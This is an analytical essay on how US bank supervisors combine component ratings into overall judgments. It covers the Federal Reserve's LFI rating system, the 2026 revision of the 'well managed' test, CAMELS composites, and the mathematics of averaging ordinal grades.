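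Two commenters wanted a grade above the top one, like the "Strong" in CAMELS. The Federal Reserve refused because such a grade might suggest that it expected firms to exceed its expectations rather than meet them, and because the grade would have had no supervisory consequences. The second reason is weaker, since a firm's directors also learn from ratings what the supervisor thinks of them, and a "Strong" could convey that without any legal effect. The Federal Reserve did not mention one advantage of leaving the grade out. A firm cannot ask the supervisor to offset poor governance with exceptional capital, because the scale has no grade for exceeding expectations.

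Several commenters also asked for more quantitative measures to make the grades more consistent. The Federal Reserve said only that it would keep using such measures along with judgment.

### Words in place of digits

The switch from digits to words is a smaller change than it looks, because both scales are ordinal and the CAMELS digits already stand for words. In its May 2026 draft, the FFIEC tried to make those words more uniform, with one set of terms for a bank's financial condition and another for its risk management ("effective", "adequate", "inadequate" and "deficient"). The LFI system also still uses digits, with a 1 and a 2 in the names of its failing grades.

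Words do not stop anyone from averaging. Take two invented groups. Group A has Broadly Meets Expectations for capital and liquidity and a Deficient-1 for governance, and Group B has Conditionally Meets Expectations for all three. If an analyst codes the four grades from best to worst as 1, 2, 3 and 4, the averages are

A: (1 + 1 + 3) / 3 ≈ 1.67  
B: (2 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 2

and A looks better. But the definitions do not say that the four grades are equally far apart. A second analyst, who thinks that failing is much worse than passing with conditions, could code them as 1, 2, 6 and 7. The order is the same, but now the averages are

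A: (1 + 1 + 6) / 3 ≈ 2.67  
B: (2 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 2

and B looks better. Nothing in the rating system can settle which analyst is right, because each has added an opinion about distances that the examiners never gave.

Some comparisons do not depend on which numbers the analysts assign to the grades. B's worst grade, a conditional pass, is better than A's, a Deficient-1. A also has one failing grade, while B has none. A supervisor who wants to combine ordinal grades without assuming how far apart they are has to use rules like comparing the worst grades or counting the failing ones.

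Numerical ratings have the same problem, but it is easier to miss. Anyone can average a bank's six CAMELS ratings without noticing that they have assumed equal distances between the ratings, whereas someone who wants to average LFI grades has to choose the numbers first. That is a modest advantage of using words. A small disadvantage was that the Federal Reserve had to amend three provisions in its regulations that required a numerical composite of 1 or 2, so that they would also accept a firm that was "satisfactory" under a system without numbers.

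Naming grades with words can also mislead readers in ways that numbering them can't. The 2017 proposal called the two passing grades "Satisfactory" and "Satisfactory Watch", and the Federal Reserve renamed them to match their definitions more closely.

### A pass that is also a warning

Conditionally Meets Expectations is the hardest of the four grades to interpret. Legally, it counts as satisfactory wherever the Federal Reserve's rules ask for a satisfactory rating, and a firm with this grade in all three components qualifies as well managed. But by definition, the firm has material weaknesses that could put its future at risk, and it should expect a failing grade if it does not deal with them. The grade therefore also serves as a warning, which works only if the firm believes that the downgrade will come.

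The Federal Reserve first proposed that a firm should generally have no more than 18 months to resolve the problems behind this grade. Commenters objected that many problems take longer, especially those that require large infrastructure investments, and that a firm making progress in good faith should not be downgraded. The final rule has no fixed limit, and the Federal Reserve instead sets a timetable for each problem. It does not intend the grade to last for "a prolonged period", but it accepts that changes to computer systems may take a long time. Until the work is finished, the firm must have effective temporary measures to contain the risk.

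A firm can therefore keep the conditional grade for years. Suppose a firm gets it for capital in 2022 because an old computer system produces unreliable figures about its loans, and it agrees to replace the system by 2025. Shortly before it finishes, examiners find a fault in how it estimates trading losses, which would justify a conditional grade by itself. The rule allows the firm to keep the grade while it works on the second problem, unless that problem is part of a pattern of "deeper or prolonged" weakness. An examiner could argue that three years of material weaknesses are such a pattern, but no deadline forces the examiner to do so. If the firm's other grades are good, it still counts as well managed throughout.

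This flexibility has some merit, because a strict limit of 18 months would have forced the Federal Reserve either to fail a group that was sensibly replacing an old system or to encourage it to patch the system in a hurry. But a warning repeated every year without consequence soon loses its force. The grade also doesn't show whether a firm is improving or getting worse. A firm may receive it after falling from the top grade, or after rising from a Deficient-1 once its repairs are well advanced, even if it is still under an active enforcement action.

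Outsiders cannot check how long firms keep the grade. The Federal Reserve's regular reports show composite ratings for smaller groups but divide large ones only into well managed and not well managed. A large group with the top grade in everything and one with three long-standing warnings therefore appear in the same category.

### The 2018 argument against a composite

Several commenters in 2017 wanted the Federal Reserve to add a composite rating, which they said would give a fuller view of each firm's health. One wanted the Federal Reserve to use only the composite to decide whether a firm was well managed.

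The Federal Reserve answered that the three grades already communicated its assessment of each area critical to a firm's strength, and the consequences. It said a composite was unlikely to add information and could "dilute the clarity and impact" of the separate grades. For example, directors whose firm receives a failing grade for liquidity may take too much comfort from an acceptable overall grade.

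A composite adds information only if examiners set it by judgment, as they do in CAMELS, where two banks with identical component ratings can receive different composites. If a fixed rule produces the composite, anyone who knows the rule and the three grades can work it out. The Federal Reserve's comparison of the two systems likewise describes the 2004 composite as an overall assessment supported by examiners' judgment about how much each component mattered to the firm. When the Federal Reserve dropped the composite for large firms, it dropped the only grade in which examiners recorded that judgment. Its test for "well managed" treats the three components the same way at every large firm.

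## How separate grades become one decision

The Federal Reserve gives JPMorgan Chase & Co. three grades but must also decide whether the company is well managed, because the company's legal powers depend on the answer. An aggregation rule is any procedure that turns several grades into one grade or one decision. The large-institution system has no formal composite rating, but it uses a fixed aggregation rule to decide whether a firm is well managed. Since the Federal Reserve treats the three grades together as equivalent to a composite, large firms in effect have a composite with two values, yes and no.

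### The test before and after January 2026

Until 16 January 2026, a holding company with a failing grade (Deficient-1 or Deficient-2) in any of the three components was not considered well managed, however good its other two grades were. The Federal Reserve reasoned in 2018 that a firm is not in satisfactory condition overall unless it is sound in each of the three areas. Randal Quarles, a former vice chair for supervision at the Federal Reserve, called this the "ascetic principle", according to Sullivan & Cromwell.

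Under the present test, a firm is well managed if at least two of its three grades are passes and the third is no worse than a Deficient-1. Two Deficient-1s or a single Deficient-2 still disqualifies it.

Each of the three components can have any of four grades, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible combinations. The old test required one of the two passing grades in every component, which leaves

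2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations.

Those eight still pass. The new test adds the combinations with exactly one Deficient-1. Any of the three components can have it, and each of the other two can have either passing grade, so there are

3 × 2 × 2 = 12 more, or 20 in all.

Real firms are not spread evenly over the 64 combinations, so the number of firms that pass may not be two and a half times as high. A few examples show where the two tests differ.

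| Capital | Liquidity | Governance and controls | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionally Meets | Conditionally Meets | Conditionally Meets | Pass | Pass |
| Broadly Meets | Broadly Meets | Deficient-1 | Fail | Pass |
| Conditionally Meets | Conditionally Meets | Deficient-1 | Fail | Pass |
| Broadly Meets | Deficient-1 | Deficient-1 | Fail | Fail |
| Broadly Meets | Broadly Meets | Deficient-2 | Fail | Fail |

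The Federal Reserve defended the change by saying that, since 2018, firms with one Deficient-1 and two passing grades had generally been strong enough to stay safe and sound even under stress. It also wanted to bring the test closer to its other rating systems, none of which bases a composite on one component alone.

That comparison is only partly right for CAMELS. A bank with a 4 for liquidity cannot normally get a composite of 2, and a bank with a 3 for management does not count as well managed, whatever its composite. So one bad component can also make a bank lose that status, though a 3 for earnings will not necessarily do so.

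### How many firms the change affects

In the third quarter of 2025, 17 of the 36 firms in the system did not count as well managed under the old test. When the Federal Reserve applied the new test to the same grades, 10 holding companies failed on their own three grades. The total rises to 14 if it includes groups that fail because of a subsidiary bank's CAMELS ratings, or because of the equivalent ratings for a foreign group's US operations.

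In *Final Notice Adopting Revisions to the Large Financial Institution Rating System*, a staff memo to the Board, Chaffee, Hewko and colleagues (2025) explained why only three of the seven holding companies that would pass the new test would also be well managed under the Bank Holding Company Act. The other four still had a composite or management rating of 3 or worse at a bank, or an unsatisfactory foreign equivalent. Under the old test, no firm in that quarter failed because of those ratings alone, but they now determine the outcome for these four.

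The number of failing firms was already falling before the test changed. Sullivan & Cromwell noted that 23 of 36 firms were failing at the end of 2024, so six firms had recovered their status within nine months under the strict rule. In June 2026, Campbell reported that roughly 80% of firms were well managed, which was a sharp increase from 2024. Part of the increase may come from the new test and part from changes in the firms or in how examiners grade them, but the percentage alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

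Nearly every large group is a financial holding company, so "well managed" status matters a good deal. A group that loses that status typically signs a confidential agreement with the Federal Reserve, which has hardly ever gone on to remove a group's standing as a financial holding company.

The Federal Reserve also found that total assets at firms that were well managed throughout 2020–2025 grew by about 6.7% a year. Firms that lost the status grew by about 3.5% in the year before the downgrade and about 1.1% in the year after. The restrictions may have caused some of this slowdown. But these firms were already growing only about half as fast as the well-managed firms, and the Federal Reserve acknowledged that their underlying problems, or the work of fixing them, could also explain the slowdown. Some commenters doubted that faster growth was a benefit, since a badly managed firm becomes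 riskier as it grows.

The Federal Reserve also reported that in the second quarter of 2025, large firms that were not well managed had an average ratio of high-quality capital to risk-weighted assets about 3 percentage points higher than other large firms. It took this as a sign that the old test was failing financially strong firms. This is weak evidence if most of the failing grades were for governance and controls, as Sullivan & Cromwell says observers widely assumed, because ample capital does not show that a firm's internal auditors are doing their job. One commenter also pointed out that Congress requires firms to be well capitalised and well managed as two separate conditions. The Federal Reserve agreed that they are separate, but replied that financial strength is still relevant to whether a firm is well managed.

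### Barr's dissent

The Board adopted the new test by six votes to one. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, explained the vote against it in *Statement on Large Financial Institution Rating Framework* (Barr, 2025). He gave the example of a firm rated Conditionally Meets Expectations for capital and Deficient-1 for governance and controls. Such a firm has material weaknesses in its capital planning or its capital, and may also have serious deficiencies in cybersecurity, internal audit, anti-money-laundering controls and consumer compliance. Barr thought that nobody should call it well managed, and that the new test would weaken its incentive to fix these problems before expanding.

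The definition of Deficient-1 supports Barr's view because it refers to the prospects of the whole firm, not just one area. If examiners apply it literally, they have already considered whether the rest of the firm can absorb the problem, so two good grades elsewhere should not override their judgment. The Federal Reserve cites its experience for the opposite view, but its notice gives only general figures on capital and stress tests. It does not report what happened to the firms that had exactly one Deficient-1.

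Silicon Valley Bank's holding company lost its well-managed status in 2022 after a downgrade for governance and controls, according to Americans for Financial Reform, a campaign group. Critics argued that under the new test it could have kept the status until the bank failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve replied that the failure involved much more than this status. The case is evidence that the governance grade was a useful warning. It is weaker evidence for the old penalty, because the bank failed even though its holding company had lost the status.

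### Is "governance and controls" a management rating?

Barr also thought the new test was unlawful. To count as well managed under the Bank Holding Company Act, a firm needs a good enough composite and, "if such a rating is given", a satisfactory rating for management. If the grade for governance and controls is a management rating, a firm with a Deficient-1 in it cannot count as well managed. Under the old test, any failing grade disqualified a firm, so nobody needed to settle whether that grade was a management rating.

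In *Statement on Large Financial Institution Rating Framework Proposal*, Barr (2025) set out the legal argument in July, when the change was still a draft. The grade for governance and controls covers the same subjects as the CAMELS management rating, including board oversight, audit and compliance. The Federal Reserve had said in 2018 that all three components include aspects of management. Barr accepted that this could justify a stricter test than the Act requires, but not a more lenient one.

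The Federal Reserve answered that the large-institution system has never contained a management rating. Examiners assess part of a firm's management under each component. For example, the capital grade depends partly on how well the firm plans its capital, which the capital component of CAMELS covers much less. A Deficient-1 for governance and controls therefore reflects management failings less than a 3 for management in CAMELS does.

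This reply shows that the two grades differ, but perhaps not by enough. CAMELS also assesses management under several components, an overlap that the FFIEC proposed to reduce in 2026, yet it still has a management rating. But the words "if such a rating is given" show that Congress expected some rating systems not to have one. The disagreement is about whether a grade's name or its content makes it a management rating. If the name decides, a supervisor can avoid the requirement by renaming the component.

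Other commenters disputed that the new test is equivalent to a CAMELS composite of 2. They argued that the managers of a bank with that composite can and will correct its weaknesses, whereas a firm with a Deficient-1 cannot do so in the normal course of business. The Federal Reserve replied that a bank can have a 3 in one component and still get a composite of 2, and that a Deficient-1 may reflect one discrete problem. Comparing a Deficient-1 to a 3 understates how serious a Deficient-1 is. A CAMELS 3 means "less than satisfactory", while a large firm with material but repairable weaknesses would get Conditionally Meets Expectations, which is a pass.

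### Four rules for combining grades

The two tests for large firms, the CAMELS composite and the price of deposit insurance illustrate four kinds of aggregation rule. The rules differ mainly in how much a strong grade on one component can offset a weak grade on another.

| Rule | Result | Use in bank supervision | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | Each grade times its weight, added up | Part of the deposit insurance formula for small banks | Yes, at a fixed rate |
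| Worst component | The firm's worst grade | "Well managed" test before 2026 | None |
| Permitted number of failures | A pass if no more than a set number of grades fail | "Well managed" test since 2026, with a ban on any Deficient-2 | Yes, up to the limit |
| Judgment | The grade that examiners think fits the whole firm | CAMELS composite | Yes, within the limits of the definitions |

#### Weighted averages and deposit insurance

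The FDIC charges banks for insuring their deposits. For established banks with less than $10 billion of assets, it works out the price from several financial ratios and a weighted average of the six CAMELS components. LegalFix's *Section 327.16*, a copy of the regulation, gives the weights as 25% for capital, 20% for asset quality, 25% for management, and 10% each for earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. With each component's initial standing for its grade, the average is

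0.25C + 0.20A + 0.25M + 0.10E + 0.10L + 0.10S.

The weights of 25% each for capital and management were still in force in August 2026, according to CustomsMobile. The FDIC had already used the same weights in the method it replaced in 2016.

The earlier bank, with a 5 for liquidity and a 2 for everything else, has a weighted average of 2 + 0.10 × 3 = 2.3. A second bank, with a 3 for capital, a 3 for management and a 2 for everything else, has an average of 2 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 2.5. The first bank has the better average, although examiners who follow the CAMELS definitions would give it a composite of 4 or 5 and the second bank a 2 or 3.

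Averaging grades is less of a problem for the FDIC than for a supervisor who has to decide whether a firm may expand. The average is only one input to a bank's insurance rate, and the composite separately limits how low or high that rate can be. The FDIC also took the formula from a statistical model that estimates a bank's probability of failure over three years, so it can check the results against which banks fail. If the average helps predict failures, it is useful for setting rates even though the grades have no true distances between them.

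A price can also change in small steps. ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC Issues Final Rule on Small Bank Deposit Insurance* (2016) reported that under the formula a worse supervisory rating raises a bank's insurance rate somewhat, where before it could cause a jump. In law a firm either is or is not "well managed", so an error near that boundary matters much more than it does for a price.

According to the FDIC (2016), the formula for the safest category of small banks before 2016 was instead based on a model that predicted whether examiners would downgrade a bank from a composite of 1 or 2 to a 3 or worse within a year. The FDIC used such a downgrade as a stand-in for the risk of failure. Because the weighted average was part of an attempt to predict the examiners' judgment, it could not replace that judgment.

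#### When an average gives a definite answer

The two invented large firms with grades of (1, 1, 3) and (2, 2, 2) changed places when an analyst recoded the 3 as a 6. There is an exact point at which this happens. If *t* is the number that stands for the third grade, the first firm's average is

(1 + 1 + *t*) / 3 = (2 + *t*) / 3,

which is lower, and so better, than 2 only if *t* is less than 4.

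Some pairs of firms compare the same way by simple average under every code that keeps the grades in order. This happens when one firm's grades, sorted from best to worst, are better than the other's in at least one place and worse in none. For example, a firm with (1, 2, 3) is better than a firm with (2, 2, 3) in the first place and equal in the others, so its average is always better. A firm with (1, 1, 3) is ahead of a firm with (2, 2, 2) in the first two places but behind in the third, so the choice of code determines which firm has the better average.

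#### Worst grades and permitted failures

Both "well managed" tests avoid this problem because they depend only on the order of the grades, so renumbering the grades can't change either result. Under the old test, a firm's worst grade had to be a pass. Under the new one, the second-worst grade has to be a pass and the worst has to be Deficient-1 or better.

A worst-component rule suits dangers that strength elsewhere cannot offset, such as running out of cash. Its weakness is that one mistaken grade fails the firm. Suppose that examiners wrongly give a sound area a Deficient-1 in 5% of cases, and that mistakes in different areas are independent. The chance that a firm with three sound areas fails is then

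1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14.3% under the old test, and  
3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7% under the new one.

The new test raises fewer false alarms, but it also passes a firm with one real and serious failing, unless examiners grade that failing Deficient-2 or also fail another component.

Assuming that mistakes are independent makes the new test look better than it is, because examiners may count one deficiency in more than one component. This used to make no difference to a firm's status, since one failing grade was enough for the firm to lose its well-managed status, but now it can. A firm whose poor controls lead to a Deficient-1 for governance alone is still well managed, but it loses that status if examiners think the same controls also justify a Deficient-1 for liquidity.

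The result also depends on how the supervisor has divided the firm into components. Adriana Kugler, then also a Board governor, made this criticism of the draft in *Statement on Large Financial Institution Rating Framework Proposal* (Kugler, 2025). She agreed that one discrete deficiency should not determine a firm's status. But under the new test, several deficiencies within the same component still count as one failure. All four of Barr's examples, from cybersecurity to consumer compliance, fall under governance and controls. If the Federal Reserve graded the board of directors and the firm's controls separately, a firm that was Deficient-1 in both would fail. Kugler and Barr both favoured a composite as the remedy.

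The two tests also give firms different incentives. Under the old test, a firm with a Deficient-1 for governance had already lost its status, so a second Deficient-1 for liquidity did not change it. Under the new test, the firm keeps its status after the first Deficient-1 and loses it after the second. Firms therefore have less reason to avoid a first Deficient-1 and more reason to avoid a second. The Federal Reserve expected that the risk of falling to Deficient-2 would still give firms a reason to deal with a first Deficient-1 promptly.

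#### Judgment

An examiner who sets a CAMELS composite can consider how weaknesses interact, which the fixed rules above all leave out. A 3 for liquidity and a 3 for sensitivity to market risk may be more dangerous together if the bank would have to sell bonds at a loss to meet withdrawals. At another bank, the same two grades may come from minor, unrelated problems. A weighted average or a count of failures gives both banks the same result.

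When examiners set the composite by judgment, nobody can work it out in advance or check it by arithmetic. In practice, supervisors combine different rules. CAMELS relies on the examiner's judgment but limits it by tying the composite loosely to the worst component. The new test for large firms allows one failing grade, but never the worst grade.

### What one result leaves out

Six components with five possible grades each give 5⁶ = 15,625 profiles, which examiners reduce to five composites. The definitions divide these profiles very unevenly. A composite of 1 normally requires every component to be a 1 or a 2, which is true of 2⁶ = 64 profiles. A composite of 2 normally requires every component to be a 3 or better, which is true of 3⁶ = 729 profiles, including those 64. To count as well managed, a bank also needs a 1 or a 2 for management, which leaves 2 × 3⁵ = 486 profiles.

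Component ratings tend to move together, so probably few of the 15,625 profiles occur in practice, and less information is lost than if all of them were common. The loss does little harm to a bank's directors, who see the six component ratings beside the composite. It matters more where the law attaches a consequence to the result alone. For example, a large firm with three top grades now has the same well-managed status as one with two conditional passes and a Deficient-1.

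Compensation and loss of information are separate problems, and a rule that avoids one may make the other worse. Suppose one bank has a single 4 and five 2s, and another has six 4s. A worst-component rule allows no compensation, but it gives both banks a 4, so the result no longer shows how widespread the problems are. A simple average gives them 2.33 and 4, which preserves the difference but lets the first bank's five 2s offset its 4.

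### Arrow's theorem and grades with a shared meaning

A well-known proof shows that no way of combining several rankings into one is fully satisfactory, but it does not necessarily rule out a sound method of combining component ratings. Suppose a supervisor only ranks three firms, X, Y and Z, in each area and does not grade them.

| Component | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | X | Y | Z |
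| Liquidity | Y | Z | X |
| Governance and controls | Z | X | Y |

A supervisor who ranks firms by which one is ahead in most areas may be unable to put them in order. With three firms graded in three areas, X can be ahead of Y in two areas, Y ahead of Z in two, and Z ahead of X in two. Each firm then ranks below another, so none comes first.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that other methods cannot escape trouble either. Arrow's subject was voters who rank candidates, but the proof also works for components that rank firms. With three or more firms, no method of turning the separate rankings into one overall ranking can meet all of these conditions:

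- it gives a consistent ranking whatever the separate rankings are;
- it puts X above Y if X is ahead of Y in every component;
- its order for X and Y depends only on how each component ranks those two, and not on where Z stands;
- no single component dictates the overall order regardless of the others.

Arrow's theorem does not apply to grades with a shared meaning, because they let the supervisor compare a grade for liquidity with a grade for capital, which rankings alone do not. In the table, X is last for liquidity, Y for governance and Z for capital, and the rankings give no reason to treat these last places differently. Now suppose X's last place is a Deficient-2, Y's and Z's are Deficient-1s, and all the other grades are passes. The rankings have not changed, but a worst-component rule puts X below the other two, which removes the circle. That rule always gives a consistent order,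 though it allows ties. It also respects unanimity, compares two firms without regard to a third, and has no dictator.

The "well managed" test resembles Arrow's problem even less, because the Federal Reserve judges each firm against fixed definitions and never has to rank firms against each other.

The escape works only if a grade means the same thing in every component. The large-institution system probably meets this condition, because the same four definitions cover all three components and always refer to the safety of the whole firm. CAMELS is less likely to meet it. A 3 always means "less than satisfactory", but each component has its own description of a 3, and the FFIEC noted in 2026 that these descriptions differ in language, structure and level of detail. A rule that counts 3s treats them all alike, but an examiner who sets a composite by judgment can allow for a 3 that is more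 serious in one component than in another.

Even at large firms, a grade does not mean exactly the same thing in every component. When the Federal Reserve decides whether a firm is in troubled condition, it treats a Deficient-1 in capital or liquidity as more serious than one in governance and controls, but its "well managed" test treats all three the same.

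## Arguments and evidence for and against a composite

If examiners set a large firm's composite by judgment, they could weigh a Deficient-1 according to its cause, which the "well managed" test does not allow. The Federal Reserve considered and rejected a composite for large firms when it designed the LFI system in 2017–2018 and again when it revised the system in 2025. Commenters asked for the composite in 2017, but in 2025 the request came from the Federal Reserve's own governors, and no commenter supported it.

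### How the request changed sides

The Federal Reserve received 16 comments on its 2017 draft, from banks, trade associations, consultants and individuals, but did not say which commenters wanted a composite. Several commenters also objected that a firm would lose its well-managed status if it failed a single component. A composite was the obvious way to soften that rule, because examiners could have given such a firm an acceptable overall rating.

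In July 2025 the Board proposed to soften the rule by letting a firm keep its status with one Deficient-1. Five governors voted to publish the draft, Barr voted against and Kugler abstained, according to Mayer Brown's *Federal Reserve Proposes Changes to Rating System for Large Financial Institutions* (2025). In the draft, the Board also asked whether to add a composite and, if so, whether examiners should set it by a comprehensive assessment or start from an average of the component grades.

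Governor Lisa Cook thought a composite might be the better solution. Most large firms were failing the old test, and Cook thought this could be because they were fixing serious problems too slowly or because the system's design made too many of them fail. An overall score would let examiners look across the components and separate well-managed firms from the rest with more nuance. Kugler and Barr also favoured a composite, so three of the seven governors were on record for it.

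In November the Federal Reserve reported that none of the ten comments it received supported a composite and that several opposed one. The Fed gave this as its reason for not adding one. Cook still voted for the final version.

Those who opposed a composite agreed on little else. The Financial Services Forum (2025), which represents the eight largest American banking groups, supported the new test and saw no need for a composite "at this time" if the Board adopted it. The Forum gave no other reason. Todd Phillips (2025), who teaches law at Georgia State University, thought the new test was illegal and a composite was unnecessary, because a Deficient-1 at such a large firm could not plausibly come from an isolated fault. Shayna Olesiuk (2025) of Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, accused the Board of contradicting its 2018 view that a composite would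 add nothing and might obscure the component grades. Olesiuk also argued that each of the three areas is critical by itself, so good grades in the others should not make up for failing in one.

The charge of inconsistency is fair but does not settle the question, because the Board could have been wrong in 2018. The lack of support is weak evidence that a composite would work badly, because large banks no longer needed one once they could pass the new test despite a failing grade, and their critics did not want to give examiners another way to excuse such a grade.

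Beth Zorc (2025) of the Institute of International Bankers did ask for a better composite in the same consultation, but for the system that covers the American branches of foreign banks. These branches receive four component ratings and a composite, and Federal Reserve guidance lets examiners give a composite of 3 because of one unsatisfactory component. Zorc wanted the composite to have its own analysis and not depend too heavily on any one or two components. Banks seem to support whichever structure lets their good grades offset a bad one, which was a composite in 2017 and a rule without a composite in 2025.

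### One fault or several

Cook and Kugler's case for a composite assumes that firms with the same component grades can be in very different condition, and that examiners know which firms are in better condition. Both assumptions are plausible. Two large groups could each have Broadly Meets Expectations for capital and liquidity and a Deficient-1 for governance and controls, but one has poor controls in a single trading business, while the other has failures across internal audit, cybersecurity and compliance. Both groups count as well managed, but an examiner could give the first an acceptable composite and the second a failing one.

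Phillips denies that the first group exists. CAMELS has six components, so each covers a fairly narrow area and one bad grade may reflect an isolated problem. Phillips argues that the LFI components are so broad, and the firms so large, that a Deficient-1 must reflect either many faults or one terrible fault. The Federal Reserve's rule contradicts this, because it lets examiners give a Deficient-1 for one significant deficiency in one important business line. The Financial Services Forum quoted that passage to complain about it. Whether a firm with such a grade is still fundamentally sound depends on the fault. A firm that may be unable to pay its depositors is not, but a firm with bad records in one business might be.

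Grading the parts of each component separately would also distinguish the two groups, and would be better than a composite for counting faults. Commenters asked for such grades in 2017, partly because they thought examiners would grade different firms more consistently with them. If the Federal Reserve graded audit, cybersecurity and compliance separately, the second group's directors would see three bad grades and know what to fix. A poor composite would show them only that the examiners thought the firm was in worse shape than its three main grades suggested.

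Component ratings are less useful when the danger comes from a combination of weaknesses. Suppose a group relies on corporate deposits that can leave within a day, and its computer systems take a week to produce reliable figures on its cash. Its managers could cope with either problem alone. Examiners who consider each area separately might give a conditional pass for both liquidity and governance, and the group would count as well managed. An examiner who had to give one grade for the whole group would have a reason to consider the two problems together.

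The LFI system already leaves some room for this, since examiners may count one deficiency in more than one component, and so could lower the liquidity grade because of the slow figures. But Tabitha Edgens (2025), writing for the Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association, wants the Federal Reserve to end this practice, so that one problem cannot produce two Deficient-1s. If it did, examiners would have no grade in which to record that two weaknesses are worse together, and the case for a composite would be stronger.

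### Sorting firms for attention

Supervisors have to decide where to send their best examiners first, and a composite lets them rank banks on a single scale. Without one, a supervisor can be sure that one bank is rated better than another only if its ratings are at least as good in every component and better in at least one.

That happens less often as the number of components grows. Imagine that every combination of ratings were equally common. In one component with five grades, the first bank is at least as good as the second in 15 of the 25 possible pairs, a probability of 0.6. Either bank may be the better one, so the share of pairs with a clear order is about

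2 × 0.6⁶ ≈ 9% for the six CAMELS components.

The same calculation for three components with four grades gives 2 × 0.625³ ≈ 49%, or 46% after removing pairs with identical grades. Ratings tend to move together in practice, so both shares are probably higher. Still, the components alone leave far more pairs of banks unranked under CAMELS.

CAMELS also covers far more banks than the LFI system. Six ratings for each of 8,500 institutions would make about 51,000 ratings, while the 36 firms in the LFI system had 108 between them, few enough for one person to read in an afternoon. The need to sort banks is therefore a good argument for a composite in CAMELS but a weak one in the LFI system.

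Even in CAMELS, the composite sorts banks rather coarsely, because thousands of banks share five grades. For some purposes, a component rating is also more useful. When interest rates rise quickly, for example, a supervisor learns more from a list of banks with poor market-risk ratings than from a list of those with poor composites.

### Who answers for the whole firm

An examiner who gives a bank a composite rating of 2 is judging the bank to be fundamentally sound. If the bank fails six months later, an investigator can ask what the examiner knew and why the rating was not worse. In the LFI system, the examiners responsible for each component can defend their own grade, and a rule determines whether the firm is well managed, so nobody has to write down a separate judgment that the firm as a whole is safe.

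The difference is smaller than it sounds, because the definitions of all four LFI grades refer to the safety of the whole firm. An examiner who gives a firm's liquidity a passing grade is judging that its liquidity does not put the firm at significant risk. The separate grades still leave out risks that arise between the areas.

A composite also makes examiners accountable only if they explain it. Edgens says that banks often receive little explanation of their ratings, and the Bank Policy Institute wants each examination report to explain fully how the component ratings affected the composite. This would take little effort and would be useful even to people who think examiners are too lenient. Amy Ledig (2025) of the Independent Community Bankers of America reports that small banks generally value CAMELS but find that examiners apply it inconsistently, from one examination to the next and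 between agencies. Written explanations would make these inconsistencies easier to find.

The public cannot hold examiners to account in either system because it does not see the grades. In 2017, one commenter asked the Federal Reserve to publish the LFI grades. The Federal Reserve refused because it thought publication would make firms and supervisors less candid.

### What a composite may hide

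In 2018 the Federal Reserve argued that a composite could dilute the component grades. This assumes that a good overall grade would distract directors from the components. It probably would distract some, but the Federal Reserve offered no evidence of this. Supervisors could have looked for evidence, because bank directors had been receiving both composite and component CAMELS ratings for two decades.

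The danger is greater when people see only the overall result. Foreign banks with several kinds of operation in the United States receive a rating for their combined American operations, and this rating has no components of its own. Zorc complains that its standards are vague and that banks cannot tell how examiners derive it from the separate ratings of their branches and subsidiaries. Nobody proposed a rating without components for large American groups. Cook and Kugler wanted to add a composite to the three grades, so directors would still have seen a failing grade for liquidity.

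Leaving out the composite does not prevent concealment either, because a firm's well-managed status can now hide a Deficient-1.

### When one component decides

Bankers' main complaint about the CAMELS composite is that it often repeats the management rating. Edgens writes in a letter that a 3 for management "almost invariably" produces a composite of 3, whatever the other ratings. Edgens gives no figures, but the claim fits the agencies' finding that management has been the most influential component.

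The composite for foreign banks' branches is even more lopsided, because only one of its four components, asset quality, is financial. The others are risk management, operational controls and compliance. Zorc says a weak anti-money-laundering programme can lower all three of those ratings together, and then the composite. The Federal Reserve Board justified its 2025 change partly by saying that none of its other rating systems bases a composite on one component alone, but its guidance for branches explicitly permits examiners to do so.

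One component can also dominate in a system without a composite. Before 2026, a large firm automatically lost its well-managed status if it received a single Deficient-1, whereas a CAMELS examiner who sees one 3 can consider whether it should decide the composite. Dropping the composite therefore does not resolve the complaint that one component can dominate, which is about how supervisors combine the grades.

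It can be right for one component to decide the composite, as when a bank is about to run out of cash. Edgens wants an objective method for setting the composite, which would stop examiners from giving management too much weight. But a formula would also remove the examiners' judgment about the particular bank, and that judgment is the best reason to have a composite.

### The step from 2 to 3

A bank loses its well-managed status if its composite is 3 rather than 2, so a small difference in an examiner's opinion can have large legal effects. Edgens lists several of these effects for the company that owns the bank. The company loses access to a faster procedure for proposals outside banking, needs specific consent for some foreign investments and cannot use an exemption for certain internal reorganisations. It may also hesitate to apply through the slower procedure, because doing so reveals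 to outsiders that its confidential ratings are poor.

Some evidence suggests that downgrades also affect customers. The FFIEC cites a 2016 paper by Kiser and colleagues, who found that small banks downgraded during the financial crisis expanded their business and commercial property lending less than banks that kept healthy ratings. The downgrades may have caused part of the difference, but examiners downgrade banks that are in trouble, and those banks tend to lend less anyway.

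Jeremy Kress (2025), a law professor at the University of Michigan, thinks the penalties for large groups have almost no effect. Most of the agreements these groups sign only stop them from starting new kinds of financial business or buying certain companies, and the largest groups already do almost everything the law allows. Kress and Edgens may both be right about different firms. The restrictions matter little to a group that already has every business it wants, but a good deal to one that plans to grow by buying others.

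The jump in consequences comes from the law, which has only two categories. Large firms have no composite, yet they face a similar jump when they receive a second Deficient-1. To make the jump smaller, lawmakers would have to attach milder consequences to milder grades.

The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, does something closer to this. Its staff assess a bank's business model, its governance and risk management, its risks to capital and its risks to liquidity, and give it an overall score from 1 to 4. The annual review also produces a capital requirement specific to that bank. The ECB sets this as a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets and can raise it by a fraction of a point. A worse score tends to go with a higher requirement but does not fix it mechanically. Europe therefore has a composite without so much resting on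 one boundary. (It has not escaped every problem with ordinal grades. The ECB reported an average overall score of 2.6 for 2024, which assumes that the distances between its grades are equal.)

A single grade with legal force also leads to disputes. The Bank Policy Institute has formally petitioned the Federal Reserve and the FDIC to rewrite the CAMELS criteria and make the ratings more objective. Yet banks file very few formal appeals against their own ratings. Edgens suggests that they expect to lose or fear the consequences of complaining. The LFI system has no composite, but banks and their critics still argue about its grade for governance and controls, which is the one most likely to lead to a firm losing its status.

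### What studies of ratings have measured

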